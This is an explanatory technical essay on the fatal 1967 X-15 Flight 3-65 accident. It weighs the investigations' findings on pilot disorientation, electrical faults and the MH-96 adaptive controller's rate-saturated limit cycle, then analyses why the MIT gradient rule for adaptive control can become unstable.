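NASA and the Air Force set up an accident board under Donald Bellman, a NASA engineer. The board reported in January 1968 after two months' work. It relied heavily on film from a cockpit camera. Searchers found the camera without its film, and engineers reasoned that the wind had carried the lighter cassette further north. A search party found the cassette there on 29 November. The investigators then recreated the flight with a model, which they repositioned and photographed more than 7,000 times.

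The board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft turn off its heading because he was distracted, misread the display and possibly had vertigo. It found that the electrical disturbance had made the controls less effective and added to his workload, and that the MH-96 had then caused the break-up. The board recommended a heading display for the control room, which NASA installed, and medical tests of pilots' susceptibility to vertigo. It also advised against using one display for two purposes.

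The board was most puzzled that Adams had seemed unaware of the drift even though his instruments showed it correctly. But the programme member in the 2015 history remembers the instruments as unreliable and perhaps the reason for Adams's confusion. Both accounts could be true, since the ball could have shown the right heading while the computer's speed and altitude were wrong. A pilot with two warning lights on also has reason to doubt even correct readings.

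### NASA looks again

NASA reopened the case decades later because it was planning for new aircraft and spacecraft. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the crash the only fatal aerospace accident on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. It tried to settle remaining questions about how the systems had failed and how people and machines had interacted. A companion paper, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), focuses on the electrical, control and instrument failures and argues that these failures substantially influenced the pilot's decisions.

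The human-factors analysis by Barshi and colleagues traces the accident back beyond Adams's misreading of a needle to management's failure to require tests of the experimental equipment, whose arcing set off the problems that followed. The more immediate cause was that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control warned Adams that he might face control problems and false data. Once the computer malfunctioned, he had no reliable backup source of information at high altitude. His workload was extremely high when he switched to manual control.

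They also conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when the signs were clear. An abort then would have freed Adams from the wing-rocking and the tracking task, leaving him to check his heading and prepare for re-entry. It would not have kept the X-15 out of thin air, because most of the signs came when the engine had stopped or was about to. The criticism of ground control seems fair, although it is much easier to make with a timeline in hand. Adams and his colleagues were used to things going wrong on X-15 flights.

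Merlin and colleagues argue that the "true cause" was that Adams lost track of what the display was showing, and that a better display would have helped more than medical screening. That mistake explains the yaw commands after 10:33:05, but not the drift that began a minute earlier. The electrical fault more likely started the accident, though the display made it much worse.

### Was Adams disoriented?

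The sharpest disagreement is about vertigo, or spatial disorientation, a false sense of the aircraft's attitude or motion. The board's flight surgeon, Robert Matejka, thought it could have played a significant part. Adams had reported vertigo on his X-15 flights, and it lasted until re-entry, longer than it did for other pilots. In an earlier test, examiners had spun him in a chair and timed the involuntary eye movements that followed, with "extremely abnormal" results. Matejka also pointed out that a pilot fighting vertigo might concentrate on a single needle, as Adams seems to have done.

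The medical evidence is weaker than it sounds. The Army once rejected pilots over the same test, and many of them went on to fly very well for other countries. Some vertigo was normal for X-15 pilots, because hard acceleration with the nose up makes the inner ear register a false climb. Adams recognised the sensation and had completed six flights despite it. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* suggests that he may have played down how bad it was, since no pilot wanted to be grounded, but this is a guess.

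Merlin and colleagues accept that Adams probably had an illusion caused by the end of the engine's thrust, and that it may explain why he failed to check his other instruments. They treat the illusion as a contributing factor that did not incapacitate him. Barshi and colleagues go further and call the board's idea speculation. They find no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the powered climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

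That finding does not quite cover the half-minute after 10:33:05, when Adams made the yaw commands. Still, three things could explain the mistake without a medical cause: he was overloaded, he had a habit from many hours of training, and the needle appeared to confirm what he was doing. Vertigo may have made matters worse, but nobody can now tell.

### Two losses of control

Adams lost control of the X-15-3 twice, and the MH-96 controller played a different part each time. The first time, the aircraft turned sideways above the atmosphere and spun when it met thicker air. The controller contributed by letting electrical noise interfere with the rockets, not by oscillating. Barshi and colleagues list this design as a contributing factor because a failure in the control system could interfere with the pilot's control. On the other two X-15s, the pilot always worked the rockets with a separate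 stick, so the same noise could not have switched them off. But the noise came from arcing in the probe, and Adams's own yaw commands turned the nose further.

The second loss of control began after the spin had stopped, and it directly involved the MH-96. Barshi and colleagues conclude that loads from the MH-96's limit cycle destroyed the aircraft. They add that Adams was supposed to disengage the system when he took the left-hand stick at 10:33:05, and that the evidence indicates he forgot. If he had disengaged it, the limit cycle probably would not have occurred. He would still have had to pull out of an inverted dive without its dampers, so he might not have survived.

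Merlin and colleagues say electrical transients kept the controller from lowering its gain during the dive. The timing is evidence against this, because the disturbance from the probe ended at 10:33:53, 44 seconds before the limit cycle began.

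## Did the controller's adaptation cause the fatal oscillation?

The adaptation probably did not cause the fatal oscillation, although it is one reason the MH-96 ran at such high gains. The answer depends on which part of the controller one means, because only the gain changer, which altered the gain in flight, was adaptive. If an engineer had set the same gain by hand and left it alone, the X-15-3 would have had the same feedback with no adaptation.

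Specialists have explained the oscillation in different ways. NASA's engineers wrote in 1971 that saturation in one axis had removed control in another. In 2008, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated a failure on one side of the tail and stressed that the MH-96 had no stability proof. Jeb Orr and Cornelius Dennehy, who had both worked on NASA's 2014 review, concluded in 2017 that the adaptation dynamics had not been a cause. They blamed the structural filters, which kept the controller from exciting airframe vibrations.

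### Pitch and roll on one tail

In 1971, NASA discussed the accident in only a few sentences and attributed it to the same problem as the two earlier incidents. Pitch and roll shared the same tail surfaces, so saturation in one axis took away control and damping in the other.

The loss can be partial. If pitch control requires both halves of the tail to move at 20 degrees per second, each half has only 6 of its maximum 26 degrees per second left for roll, even if the controller has chosen the roll gain well.

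NASA's explanation fits the circumstances. An aircraft that has just come out of a spin is moving a lot in every axis, so the controller was commanding a lot of tail movement. But the explanation covers only motions that persisted because nothing damped them. It doesn't explain how the controller itself could have produced the oscillation whose loads, according to Barshi and colleagues, broke up the aircraft.

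NASA also doesn't explain why the pitch axis saturated on the last flight. In the earlier incident it describes in detail, the pitch gain was far above critical and the gain changer had failed to reduce it. The same failure on the last flight would make the adaptation partly responsible, but NASA reported no gain for that flight, so one can't assume it happened again.

### How a damper can start to drive the motion

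The missing step is how a control signal changes when an actuator reaches its top speed (rate limiting). Engineers usually study this with a describing function, which approximates a nonlinear part as a gain and a phase lag that depend on the size of the signal. In a thesis on rate limiting, Klyde derives the exact describing function for a rate-limited element and uses an X-15 limit cycle as a case study.

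A sinusoidal command with an amplitude of *A* degrees and a frequency of *f* cycles per second has a peak rate of 2π*fA* degrees per second. To stay within the actuators' limit of 26 degrees per second, the amplitude can be at most 4.1 degrees at one cycle per second and 1.4 degrees at three.

Beyond that threshold the surface falls behind. Once the command is about 1.9 times the threshold or larger, the surface never catches up for more than an instant. It travels back and forth in straight lines at 26 degrees per second, and it is still going up when the command has already turned down. It reverses only when the two meet. If *r* is the size of the command divided by the threshold, then for *r* above 1.9

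effective gain = 4 / (π*r*), and phase lag = arccos(π / (2*r*)).

At twice the threshold, the surface delivers 64 per cent of the commanded swing and lags by 38 degrees. At three times the threshold, these figures are 42 per cent and 58 degrees.

The lag is the main problem, because a damper removes energy from a motion only while it pushes against that motion. The fraction of normal damping that remains equals the effective gain times the cosine of the lag. At a lag of 90 degrees the damper provides no damping, and beyond 90 degrees it adds energy to the motion.

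Rate saturation alone brings the lag close to 90 degrees but never past it. This can make a damper ineffective, as NASA described, but the damper drives the motion only if something else, such as a structural filter, adds more lag. The 30 degrees of filter lag in the table is a figure invented for illustration.

| Command relative to threshold | Swing at 1 cycle per second | Swing at 3 cycles per second | Lag from saturation | Damping left, no filter | Damping left, 30° filter lag |
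|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1° | 1.4° | 0° | 100% | 87% |
| 2 | 8.3° | 2.8° | 38° | 50% | 24% |
| 3 | 12.4° | 4.1° | 58° | 22% | 1% |
| 4 | 16.6° | 5.5° | 67° | 13% | −4% |

An engineer who tested this filter with small movements would see the damping fall by 13 per cent and might well accept that. But with commands four times the threshold, the same controller adds energy to the oscillation. The motion then grows into a limit cycle, in which the air removes as much energy per cycle as the controller adds. This calculation does not require the gain to change.

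Orr and Dennehy's 2017 analysis supports a mechanism of this kind for Flight 3-65. They reproduced the recorded limit cycle and found that the adaptation dynamics (the way the gain changer varied the gain over time) were not a causal factor. They traced the fault to the structural filters, whose designers had not allowed for rate saturation. This is plausible because the engineers had added the filter late, as a compromise between vibration and lag.

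Their account rests on better evidence than the others. Preparatory work by Orr and colleagues had combined reconstructed flight data with analysis and simulation of the MH-96. If a simulation reproduces the recorded data, engineers can change one part at a time and see the effect, which they can't do with an argument from general principles. But a different combination of faults might still produce the same trace. The 2017 result also isn't an independent check on NASA's 2014 review, because Orr was that review's technical lead, according to a notice for a lecture by Orr.

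Barshi and colleagues write that during the limit cycle the surfaces swung to the limits of their travel, at their top speed and at a high frequency. NASA gives the MH-96's servos a range of 15 degrees either side of trim. At the top speed of 26 degrees per second, a surface needs 2.3 seconds to swing through that whole range and back, which is not a high frequency. At three cycles per second, it could move only 2.2 degrees either way. So the surfaces either stopped well short of full travel or oscillated more slowly than the description suggests.

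### The simulated failure of 2008

Dydek and colleagues had explained the crash differently nine years earlier. They built a computer model of the X-15 and the MH-96. To represent the electrical disturbance, they cut the effectiveness of the right half of the horizontal tail by 80 per cent, 80 seconds into a simulated flight. The imbalance made the nose drift until it pointed about 15 degrees off course, and it stayed near that angle for a while. The aircraft then went into a spin, and an oscillation appeared in the circuit that adjusted the gain.

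They concluded that the sudden change had left the aircraft too different from the one its designers had modelled, and that the MH-96's range of gains could not make up for the difference. They also wrote that the crash highlighted the lack of an "analytically based proof of stability".

The simulated sequence closely resembles the real one, but the resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems because the causes differed. In the simulation, half of the tail lost its effect for the rest of the flight, and nobody has reported such a failure on the X-15-3. The real disturbance was electrical noise, which ended before the limit cycle began. The simulated aircraft also followed the path of a typical high-altitude mission, with a simple controller that corrected errors in speed and altitude in place of the pilot. Its nose therefore drifted without the misread needle and mistaken yaw commands of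 the real flight.

Dydek and colleagues wrote that recorded data from the crash were not available, so they took the order of events from a published history. Some data did survive, and Barshi and colleagues show plots of the MH-96's gains and other transmitted measurements throughout the flight. The 2008 simulation did not use these data and was checked only against a list of nine events. It did not match all nine, because the simulated wing-rocking was not excessive and the simulated aircraft never came out of its spin.

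The simulated aircraft's failure to recover from its spin matters because the real limit cycle began seven seconds after Adams had stopped the spin. In Dydek's thesis, which describes the same simulation in more detail, the gain circuit's oscillation appears between 250 and 275 seconds, while the aircraft is still spinning. Dydek also warns that the model probably stops being accurate soon after the dive begins, somewhere between 250 and 300 seconds. The oscillation that is supposed to match the accident therefore appears when the model may already be inaccurate.

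The model also left out the structural notch filter and the limit on surface speed, which the 2017 analysis found to be essential. Dydek omitted the filter because the simulated aircraft was rigid and had no vibrations to suppress, and he modeled the servo as a simple multiplication. The surfaces could move 30 degrees either way, but the thesis sets no limit on their speed. With the actuator characteristics it gives, a surface lags a command at three cycles per second by less than 3 degrees of phase, however large the command is. On the real aircraft, the surface would have lagged by 58 degrees for a command at three times the rate-saturation threshold. The oscillation in the simulation therefore did not come from a rate-saturated loop with a structural filter.

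The simulation shows that an asymmetric failure could defeat a controller like the MH-96, but it is weak evidence about what happened in 1967.

Specialists in adaptive control disagree about what the crash teaches. Dydek and colleagues use it to illustrate a missing stability proof, while Hovakimyan, in lecture slides, blames a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller", meaning one that tolerated too little deviation from its designers' assumptions. Hovakimyan's explanation is closer to the 2017 finding, because the loop behaved well in small movements and failed once the actuators saturated. But the slides do not separate the adaptation from the rest of the controller.

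### A modern controller on the same flight

Dydek and colleagues then examined how a modern design would have performed. They chose ten trim points, combinations of speed and altitude at which the forces on the aircraft balance. For each one, they used linear-quadratic control to compute feedback gains that would keep the errors small without too much control movement. The controller also added up certain errors over time, so that a small but persistent error would eventually produce a correction.

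An adaptive part added a weighted sum of the measured motions, plus a constant, to each of the baseline controller's surface commands. Its reference model was the aircraft with the baseline controller and healthy actuators. The adaptation law changed the weights according to the difference between the real aircraft and this model. The designers derived the law with Lyapunov's method, which proves stability by showing that an energy-like quantity can't grow. They also bounded the weights.

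The modern controller estimated the part of the error that arose when a control surface reached the end of its travel, and subtracted it before adapting. If the controller commands 40 degrees and the surface stops at 30, for example, the missing 10 degrees cause an error that no choice of weights can remove. Without the subtraction, the adaptation law would keep increasing the weights in response to that error.

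In the simulated failure, the right half of the tail had a fifth of its normal effect, so the controller needed to command five times as much movement. That half's full 30 degrees of movement had the effect of only 6 degrees on a healthy surface. Even so, the aircraft completed the flight roughly as accurately as it had without any failure, with errors within about 1 per cent of the maximum altitude and 3 per cent of the maximum speed. The surfaces spent long periods at or near their limits. The simulated MH-96 lost control under the same conditions.

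The new controller handled that failure well, but it's hard to know which feature was responsible. It measured angle of attack and sideslip, accounted for how one axis disturbs another, summed errors over time, and switched between sets of gains. The MH-96 did none of these things. Dydek and colleagues did not test the baseline alone on that failure, so the ten sets of gains might have been enough. They are also a form of gain scheduling, which the Air Force had wanted the MH-96 to replace.

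Dydek's thesis compares the baseline controller with and without its adaptive part at a single condition, 60,000 feet and Mach 2.6. The adaptive part let the aircraft survive a much larger loss of control effectiveness than the baseline alone. The proof guarantees stability for a linear aircraft after any partial loss of effectiveness and at any speed of adaptation, but the simulated aircraft was nonlinear, and in the same tests it became unstable when the loss was large enough.

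The adaptive controller had particular difficulty with delay. The thesis reports that it reacted with faster and faster movements, and recommends avoiding high adaptation rates for this reason. That warning is directly relevant to the accident, because an actuator that has reached its maximum speed responds late. A lag of 58 degrees at three cycles per second is equivalent to a delay of 54 milliseconds, and the lag grows as the commands get larger. A limit on how far a surface can travel cuts off the top of the movement but adds no lag of this kind, so a controller that handles a travel limit well may still do badly when the surface is too slow.

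None of this supports the 2008 paper's boldest claim, that with the modern controller "all of the 200 flights, without a single exception" would have been safe. Dydek and colleagues tested one path, once with a healthy aircraft and once with a single type of failure, and they placed the trim points along that path rather than throughout the X-15's range of speeds and altitudes. They did not simulate the other flights, and they did not really simulate Flight 3-65 either.

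A later version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is worded more carefully, referring to "how and what if" scenarios and to how the aircraft and controller "might have" interacted to cause the crash. The redesign is again a Lyapunov-based controller with gain scheduling, and its designers describe it as accommodating magnitude saturation, the limit on how far the control surfaces can move. This still leaves out the limit on how fast they can move, which a redesign would also have to account for to prevent the oscillation that Orr and Dennehy found.

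### High gain without adaptation

Barshi and colleagues found that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near maximum gain and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the fatal limit cycle. Both findings could be true even if the gain changer did not cause the limit cycle, so they do not necessarily contradict Orr and Dennehy.

Disengaging the MH-96 removed the whole feedback loop. A controller that no longer moves the tail can't sustain an oscillation, whether its gain was adaptive or fixed. Testing the adaptation would require keeping the loop running with the gain frozen at its value when the limit cycle began. If the adaptation dynamics were not a cause, the oscillation should still appear.

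The loop tends to oscillate near maximum gain because a much smaller disturbance can then saturate the actuators. At one cycle per second, they saturate when the controller commands a swing of more than 4.1 degrees. With a gain of 0.2 (degrees of surface movement for each degree per second of roll), this takes an oscillation of about 21 degrees per second. With a gain of 1.1, it takes less than 4. Saturation weakens the actuators' response, but this may not stop the oscillation, because a high-gain loop can still have enough gain to sustain it.

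Still, the MH-96 had high gains because of its gain changer, and those gains required a structural filter, which added lag. NASA listed both the filters and the extra design analysis that high gains required among the MH-96's disadvantages. The choice of an adaptive design therefore contributed to the conditions for the accident, even if the changes in gain during the dive did not cause the oscillation.

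Another question is whether the gain changer should have stopped the oscillation. In the earlier incidents, saturation had kept the gain changer from detecting the oscillation. If something similar happened in November 1967, the adaptation failed as a safeguard. That is a valid criticism, but it does not imply that the adaptation started the oscillation. A fixed gain would have provided no such safeguard.

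NASA's later descriptions of the accident are consistent with this account. *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* attributes the start of the accident to the electrical fault in the experiment and describes the control system as a contributor. Orr, quoted in NASA (2015), explains that nobody had dealt with the limit cycle beforehand because it had seemed harmless within the flight control system and caused an accident only in combination with other failures. If Adams had not entered a spin, the X-15-3 might well have landed with the same filter, gains and hidden fault, as it had on earlier flights.

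### Could a fixed-gain controller have failed the same way?

In principle it could, and the simplified aircraft used earlier shows how. In dense air, its surface effectiveness L is 40, the delay is 0.1 seconds and the critical gain is 0.39. With a fixed gain K of 0.28 and surfaces limited to 26 degrees per second, small rolling motions die away, as expected with the gain so far below critical.

Large ones may not. If τ is the total delay, there is a borderline oscillation, neither growing nor shrinking, with

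period T = 2KLτ² / (KLτ − 1), and roll-rate amplitude = 26LT² / 32.

These formulas hold when the surfaces always move at top speed and K × L × τ is greater than 1. Here they give a period of 1.9 seconds and an amplitude of 113 degrees per second, above which any oscillation grows.

Adding a structural filter that delays the signal by another 0.02 seconds increases the total delay by a fifth and lowers the critical gain from 0.39 to 0.33. The actual gain stays at 0.28, still below the critical value, so a test with small movements would reveal no problem. But the borderline amplitude falls from 113 to 29 degrees per second, which makes the aircraft vulnerable to a disturbance about a quarter as large.

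The X-15 had a related problem before it carried any adaptive controller. On its first flight in 1959, the pilot's corrections sustained an oscillation, and rate-limited control surfaces contributed to it. The pilot closed the loop in that case, but the slow surfaces added lag in the same way.

A fixed-gain X-15 would have been less likely to break up after a spin like Adams's, because its dampers worked at lower gains and it would have taken larger motions to saturate the tail. A fixed gain has to be low enough for dense air, and this low setting also gives some protection against rate saturation. With the gain fixed at the high value the MH-96 used in thin air, the aircraft would have been in more danger on the way down, because nothing would have reduced the gain.

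The safety record can't show whether the controller's adaptation caused the oscillation. Dennehy and colleagues describe Flight 3-65 as the only case in which a single-pilot entry vehicle went out of control at hypersonic speed, so there is no similar accident to compare it with. The X-15-3, flying with the MH-96, made 65 of the programme's 199 flights. If every flight had carried the same risk, there would still have been about a one in three chance of the one fatal break-up happening to that aircraft. The X-15-3 also had a different pilot's display from the other two aircraft, and on its last flight it carried the probe whose motor began to arc.

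## Why did the gradient-based MIT rule become unstable?

The MIT rule, which the X-15 never used, adjusts a gain in the direction that should reduce the squared error between the outputs of the plant and a reference model. Its instability is separate evidence about adaptation without a stability proof, and in one respect better evidence than the crash, because here the adaptation itself was at fault.

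The rule's derivation assumes that the gain stays constant while the plant responds, and that the model has the same dynamics as the plant. If either assumption is wrong enough, the corrections come at the wrong moment and the error grows.

### One unknown gain

In the late 1950s, Whitaker's group at MIT posed a deliberately narrow problem in which the plant is stable and engineers know its dynamics, except for one positive number, k_p, that multiplies its input. On an aircraft, k_p represents the effectiveness of the control surfaces, which changes with dynamic pressure. The reference model has the same dynamics and a known gain, k_m. The controller multiplies the pilot's command r by an adjustable gain, k_c, and passes the result to the plant. If k_c equals k_m / k_p, the plant behaves exactly like the model, but the controller can't calculate this value because k_p is unknown.

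The adaptation of k_c is the only feedback in this arrangement. If k_c is held constant at any value, the plant responds to the command and settles, so any instability must come from the adaptation.

To derive the rule, let w be the response that the shared dynamics would give to the command with a gain of one. The plant's output is then y_p = k_c k_p w, and the model's is y_m = k_m w. Gradient descent needs to know how half the squared error, (y_p − y_m)² / 2, changes when k_c rises slightly. The answer is (y_p − y_m) × k_p w. The controller doesn't know k_p, but k_p w is just y_m multiplied by k_p / k_m. Since that ratio is positive, it affects only the size of the correction and not its direction, so the designer can absorb it into a constant g that sets the speed of adaptation:

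rate of change of k_c = −g (y_p − y_m) y_m.

Suppose k_p is 2 and k_m is 1, so the correct k_c is 0.5, and the controller starts with k_c at 1. Under a steady command of 1, the plant output settles at 2 and the model output at 1. With g at 0.1, k_c starts falling at 0.1 per second, then falls more slowly as the error shrinks. If the plant responded instantly, k_c would cover about two thirds of the distance to 0.5 in five seconds.

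The rule needs no air data and only the sign of k_p, not its value. It does need a command, because without one y_m is zero and k_c stops changing. If the aircraft descends into denser air with the stick centred, k_c will be wrong when the pilot next moves the stick. Lowe (1969) mentions in *Design of Model Reference Adaptive Control Systems Using Liapunov Theory* that methods that adjust parameters can build up sizeable parameter errors while there is no input.

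Designers also applied the rule to feedback gains, where its derivation is less sound. In Åström's two-gain example, the effect of each gain on the output depends on the plant's unknown parameters, so the designer replaces the unknown expression with the corresponding one from the reference model. The two expressions are equal only when the gains are already correct, so the gradient is least reliable when the gains are furthest from their correct values.

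### A larger command can destabilise the loop

A constant command gives the simplest example of instability. Take a plant that behaves like a weight on a spring with some friction. Its output y obeys

y″ + a y′ + b y = input,

where each prime means one "rate of change of", *a* is the friction and *b* the stiffness. Engineers write this plant as 1/(s² + as + b). For a constant command R, the model settles at k_m R / b. Combining the plant's equation with the MIT rule then gives an equation for the error e alone:

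e‴ + a e″ + b e′ + (g k_m k_p R² / b) e = 0.

By the standard test for such equations, the error dies away only if ab is larger than the last coefficient. The loop is therefore unstable when g k_m k_p R² exceeds ab², or ab for a plant with b = 1.

If a, b, k_m and k_p are all 1 and g is 0.5, the limit is 1. With R = 1 the left side is 0.5, and any oscillation shrinks to about 28 per cent of its size in each cycle. If the pilot doubles the command to R = 2, with the plant, model and adaptation law unchanged, the left side rises to 2 and the oscillation grows by a factor of about 2.5 in each cycle of 5.2 seconds.

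The command R appears squared because the rule multiplies the error by y_m, and R scales both y_m and the error caused by a given mistake in k_c. If the plant responded instantly, k_c would have a time constant of 2 seconds with R = 1, but only half a second with R = 2. The plant's transients take about 2 seconds to fall by two thirds. At R = 2, the rule therefore changes k_c again while the error still reflects an old value. The derivation assumes that k_c is constant, which no longer holds once k_c adapts as fast as the plant responds.

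The phase lags from the first section also explain this. At the limit, the plant's output lags its input by a quarter of a cycle, and the gain k_c lags the error by another quarter because it accumulates corrections over time. Together the lags make half a cycle, so a correction meant to reduce the error increases it. The adaptation is itself a feedback loop with its own critical gain, and the size of the pilot's command is part of the loop's gain.

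In *Dynamics of Adaptive Control*, a thesis from the Australian National University, Mareels (1986) works out which plants have this problem. A first-order lag doesn't, because it never delays a signal by a full quarter of a cycle, so with a constant command the loop is stable for any g and any R. This makes a first-order simulation a poor test of the rule. Adding an actuator with its own lag is enough to create a stability limit.

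The MIT rule was meant to minimise the error over a long period, but it reacts to the error at each instant. Mareels examines two variants that instead use a running average of past corrections and finds that they tolerate less gain than the original. Averaging adds delay to a loop that already has too much. With the first-order plant 1/(s + 1) and a memory that fades with a time constant of two seconds, the loop with averaging becomes unstable when g k_m k_p R² exceeds 0.75, whereas the original rule has no limit.

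Normalisation, which divides the correction by a measure of the signal's size, works better against large commands but does not address the next two problems.

### An oscillating command can cause resonance

Now suppose the command is a sine wave and the plant and model are identical first-order lags, so the model has no error. The loop is unstable for some combinations of command frequency and g, even though it would be stable at any adaptation speed with a constant command.

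The instability arises because the strength of the adaptation varies. How strongly the rule corrects a given error in k_c depends on the command multiplied by the model's output. Both are large near the peaks of the wave and pass through zero in between, so the correction pulses twice in every cycle. This regular change in the system's own properties makes the motion grow, much as a child standing on a swing can go higher without a push by squatting and rising twice per swing.

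The textbook case is the Mathieu equation, which dates from 1868 and describes an oscillator with a stiffness that varies regularly:

y″ + β y′ + ω₀² (1 + ε cos ωt) y = 0.

Here β is the friction, ω₀ the natural frequency, and ε and ω the size and frequency of the variation. At certain ratios of ω to ω₀, even a modest variation makes the oscillation grow. Mareels charted the stable and unstable regions for this equation and for the MIT rule, with g in place of ε, and found the charts strikingly similar. The equations differ, so this is an analogy. In both cases the border between stable and unstable is so intricate that Mareels had to compute it numerically.

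For the MIT rule, the largest safe g drops sharply around the plant's cut-off frequency, above which the plant's response begins to weaken. An engineer who tested only steady or very slow commands would miss the unsafe region. Mareels's chart shows a safe region at low g, which suggests that slower adaptation could prevent the instability.

### With the wrong model, slow adaptation can also fail

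Slow adaptation prevents the first two instabilities, but not the one caused by a large enough mismatch between the plant and the model. In Mareels's example, the designer believes the plant has a one-second delay and builds it into the model, but the real plant has no delay. The command is a sine wave at 3 radians per second, or about one cycle every two seconds. In one second the wave advances by 172 degrees, nearly half a cycle, so the model's output is high when the plant's is low. The rule adjusts k_c according to the product of the error and the model's output, so on average it moves k_c in the wrong direction.

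The theory that explains this case is averaging, an old technique from the study of oscillations that several control theorists applied to adaptive systems in the 1980s. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) gave a self-contained proof of a stability criterion for slow adaptation, and Mareels worked out the consequences for the MIT rule. If g is small, k_c hardly changes during one cycle of the command. The ups and downs of the correction within the cycle nearly cancel, and only the mean is left:

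average rate of change of k_c = −g (α k_c − β).

Here β is the mean of y_m², which is never negative, and α is the mean of y_m multiplied by the output the plant would have if k_c were 1. If α is positive, k_c settles near β / α, but if α is negative, k_c diverges. Mareels proves that when g is below some threshold, the real system behaves as this averaged one predicts, whether k_c settles or diverges.

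In the example, k_p, k_m and the command amplitude are all 1, the time constant is one second, and α is about −0.05. If g is 0.1 and k_c starts at 1, the correct value for the plant, k_c drifts to about 3 after 140 seconds and to 7 after 280. Making g ten times smaller only makes the same drift take ten times as long.

Averaging also reveals a fault that does not look like instability. The table shows the results of applying the averaged equation to the same plant and model at several frequencies. The last column gives the gain the rule was meant to find, which is the fixed gain that minimises the mean squared error.

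| Command frequency (radians per second) | Phase difference between model and plant | Where slow adaptation takes k_c | Best fixed k_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29° | 1.14 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 57° | 1.85 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 86° | 14 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 172° | runs away | −0.99 |
| 6 | 344° | 1.04 | 0.96 |

At 1 radian per second the rule is stable, and k_c converges to 1.85. But at that value, the mean squared error is about 2.4 times what it would be if the controller sent the plant no input. The rule raises the gain when it should lower it because the model's output is a poor stand-in here for the plant's sensitivity to k_c. Without a good stand-in, the rule doesn't descend the gradient of the squared error.

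The stability boundary is a phase difference of 90 degrees between the plant and the model. When adaptation is slow, it doesn't matter which of them has the extra delay, so a designer who leaves a one-second delay out of the model gets the same result as one who includes a one-second delay that the plant doesn't have. At 6 radians per second, this delay is nearly a full cycle, so the plant and model are almost in step again.

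Real commands contain many frequencies, and whether k_c converges depends on the sum of their contributions to α, each weighted by its power. Suppose the pilot holds a steady command of 1 while making a fast movement at 3 radians per second. The steady part moves k_c toward its correct value, and the fast part moves it away. Because the plant weakens fast movements, k_c diverges only if the fast part is more than about 4.5 times as large as the steady part. The same controller on the same aircraft can therefore work well on one flight and diverge on the next, depending on how the pilot flies.

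### How slow is slow enough?

Averaging proves that a safe range for g exists, but only when the command's character is known, and it may underestimate the top of that range. Mareels finds that the threshold is roughly proportional to α and inversely proportional to the square of the command's size. The theory does not cover values of g above this threshold.

The adaptation also has to be faster than the changes it is supposed to follow. Engineers call this requirement time-scale separation, meaning that the plant responds quickly, k_c adapts more slowly, and k_p changes more slowly still. There may be plenty of room between an aircraft's response, which takes a second or so, and changes in the air around it, which usually take much longer. But the speed of adaptation is proportional to g k_m k_p R², so g alone doesn't fix it. In the illustration in the first section, control effectiveness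 varied by a factor of 20 between thin and dense air. If the pilot's commands also vary in size by a factor of 10, the speed of adaptation varies by a factor of 2,000, and it is hard to keep that whole range slower than the aircraft's response and faster than the changes in the air.

In a second safe region, the command changes slowly compared with both the plant and the adaptation, so k_c follows the correct value closely. An error in the model then matters little, provided that the model and plant respond similarly to slow commands, as they usually do. The limit on g for constant commands still applies.

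Within these regions the rule is fairly robust. Mareels shows that small nonlinearities in the plant don't make it unstable, and that noise adds to the error without making k_c diverge. The rule suits machines with a steady routine and slow changes. It could work for a large antenna's drive if the motor responded within seconds and its gain drifted over hours, because the designer could then choose a very small g and know roughly what commands to expect. A fighter or rocket plane is a poor fit because its commands are less predictable and its gain can change quickly.

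The rule can even do better than the Lyapunov-based law that largely replaced it. Mareels simulated a plant and a model that both had a one-second delay, with a command at 2 radians per second. The MIT rule performed excellently, while the Lyapunov-based law was unstable, again because of timing. The MIT rule multiplies the error by the model's output, which has the same delay as the plant's. The Lyapunov-based law multiplies it by the command itself, and this plant's output lags the command by 178 degrees.

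### Did the rule ever fly?

There is little evidence that anyone flew the MIT rule. Åström's lecture lists an MIT model-reference system on the F-101A among test flights starting in the summer of 1961, but gives no result. The list also has the adaptive X-15 starting that summer, though its first adaptive flight was on 20 December. Åström refers to a textbook published in 1961, so the list may well be of planned flights.

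Lowe writes that the F-101A and the X-15 used the high-gain method, which was Honeywell's, and treats gradient adjustment as a separate category. This doesn't rule out a flight of the MIT system, since the two systems could have flown on different F-101s, or on the same one at different times. Lowe also calls the results on the two aircraft "very satisfactory", which is a strange way to describe the X-15's controller two years after Adams's death.

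In the most damaging account, Mareels writes that the MIT rule unexpectedly became unstable in "application trials with aircraft dynamics", and that people lost confidence in adaptive control based on rules of thumb. These trials could have been flights, but the phrase fits simulator trials at least as well, and Mareels names no aircraft. This evidence does not show that the MIT rule caused an accident, or even that it failed in flight.

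In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) argues that practitioners have had good reason to distrust adaptive control, and cites the "unpredictable failure of the MIT rule" as one example. This is not an independent second account, because Anderson co-supervised Mareels's thesis and also worked on the averaging theory. Engineers could not predict the failure at the time, but they can now use averaging to predict failures of slow adaptation quite well from the command's frequencies and the mismatch between the plant and the model.

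### What engineers knew by 1966

Engineers had warnings and some sensible advice long before the theory. Simulations in the early 1960s gave a rough idea of where the rule was stable and suggested that a full analysis would be complicated. In 1963 Donalson and Leondes published assumptions for using the rule safely, which Mareels quotes. The plant's gain should change slowly compared with the plant, the model and the adaptation. The adaptation should be fast compared with the effect of the command on the error. Mareels found these guidelines "disturbingly close" to the conditions theorists were deriving in the 1980s. The guidelines correspond to the safe region where commands are slow, but they omit the other safe region, where adaptation is slow compared with the command.

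Other results from the period were encouraging. Lowe reports that in simulations of simple systems, methods of this family could adjust a parameter within a tenth of the model's basic time constant. Such speed is attractive in a fast aircraft, but it means the adaptation is no longer much slower than the plant. This is dangerous when the plant has extra lags, which a simple simulated system may lack. Lowe also warns that stability becomes difficult or impossible to guarantee when many parameters must be adjusted at once.

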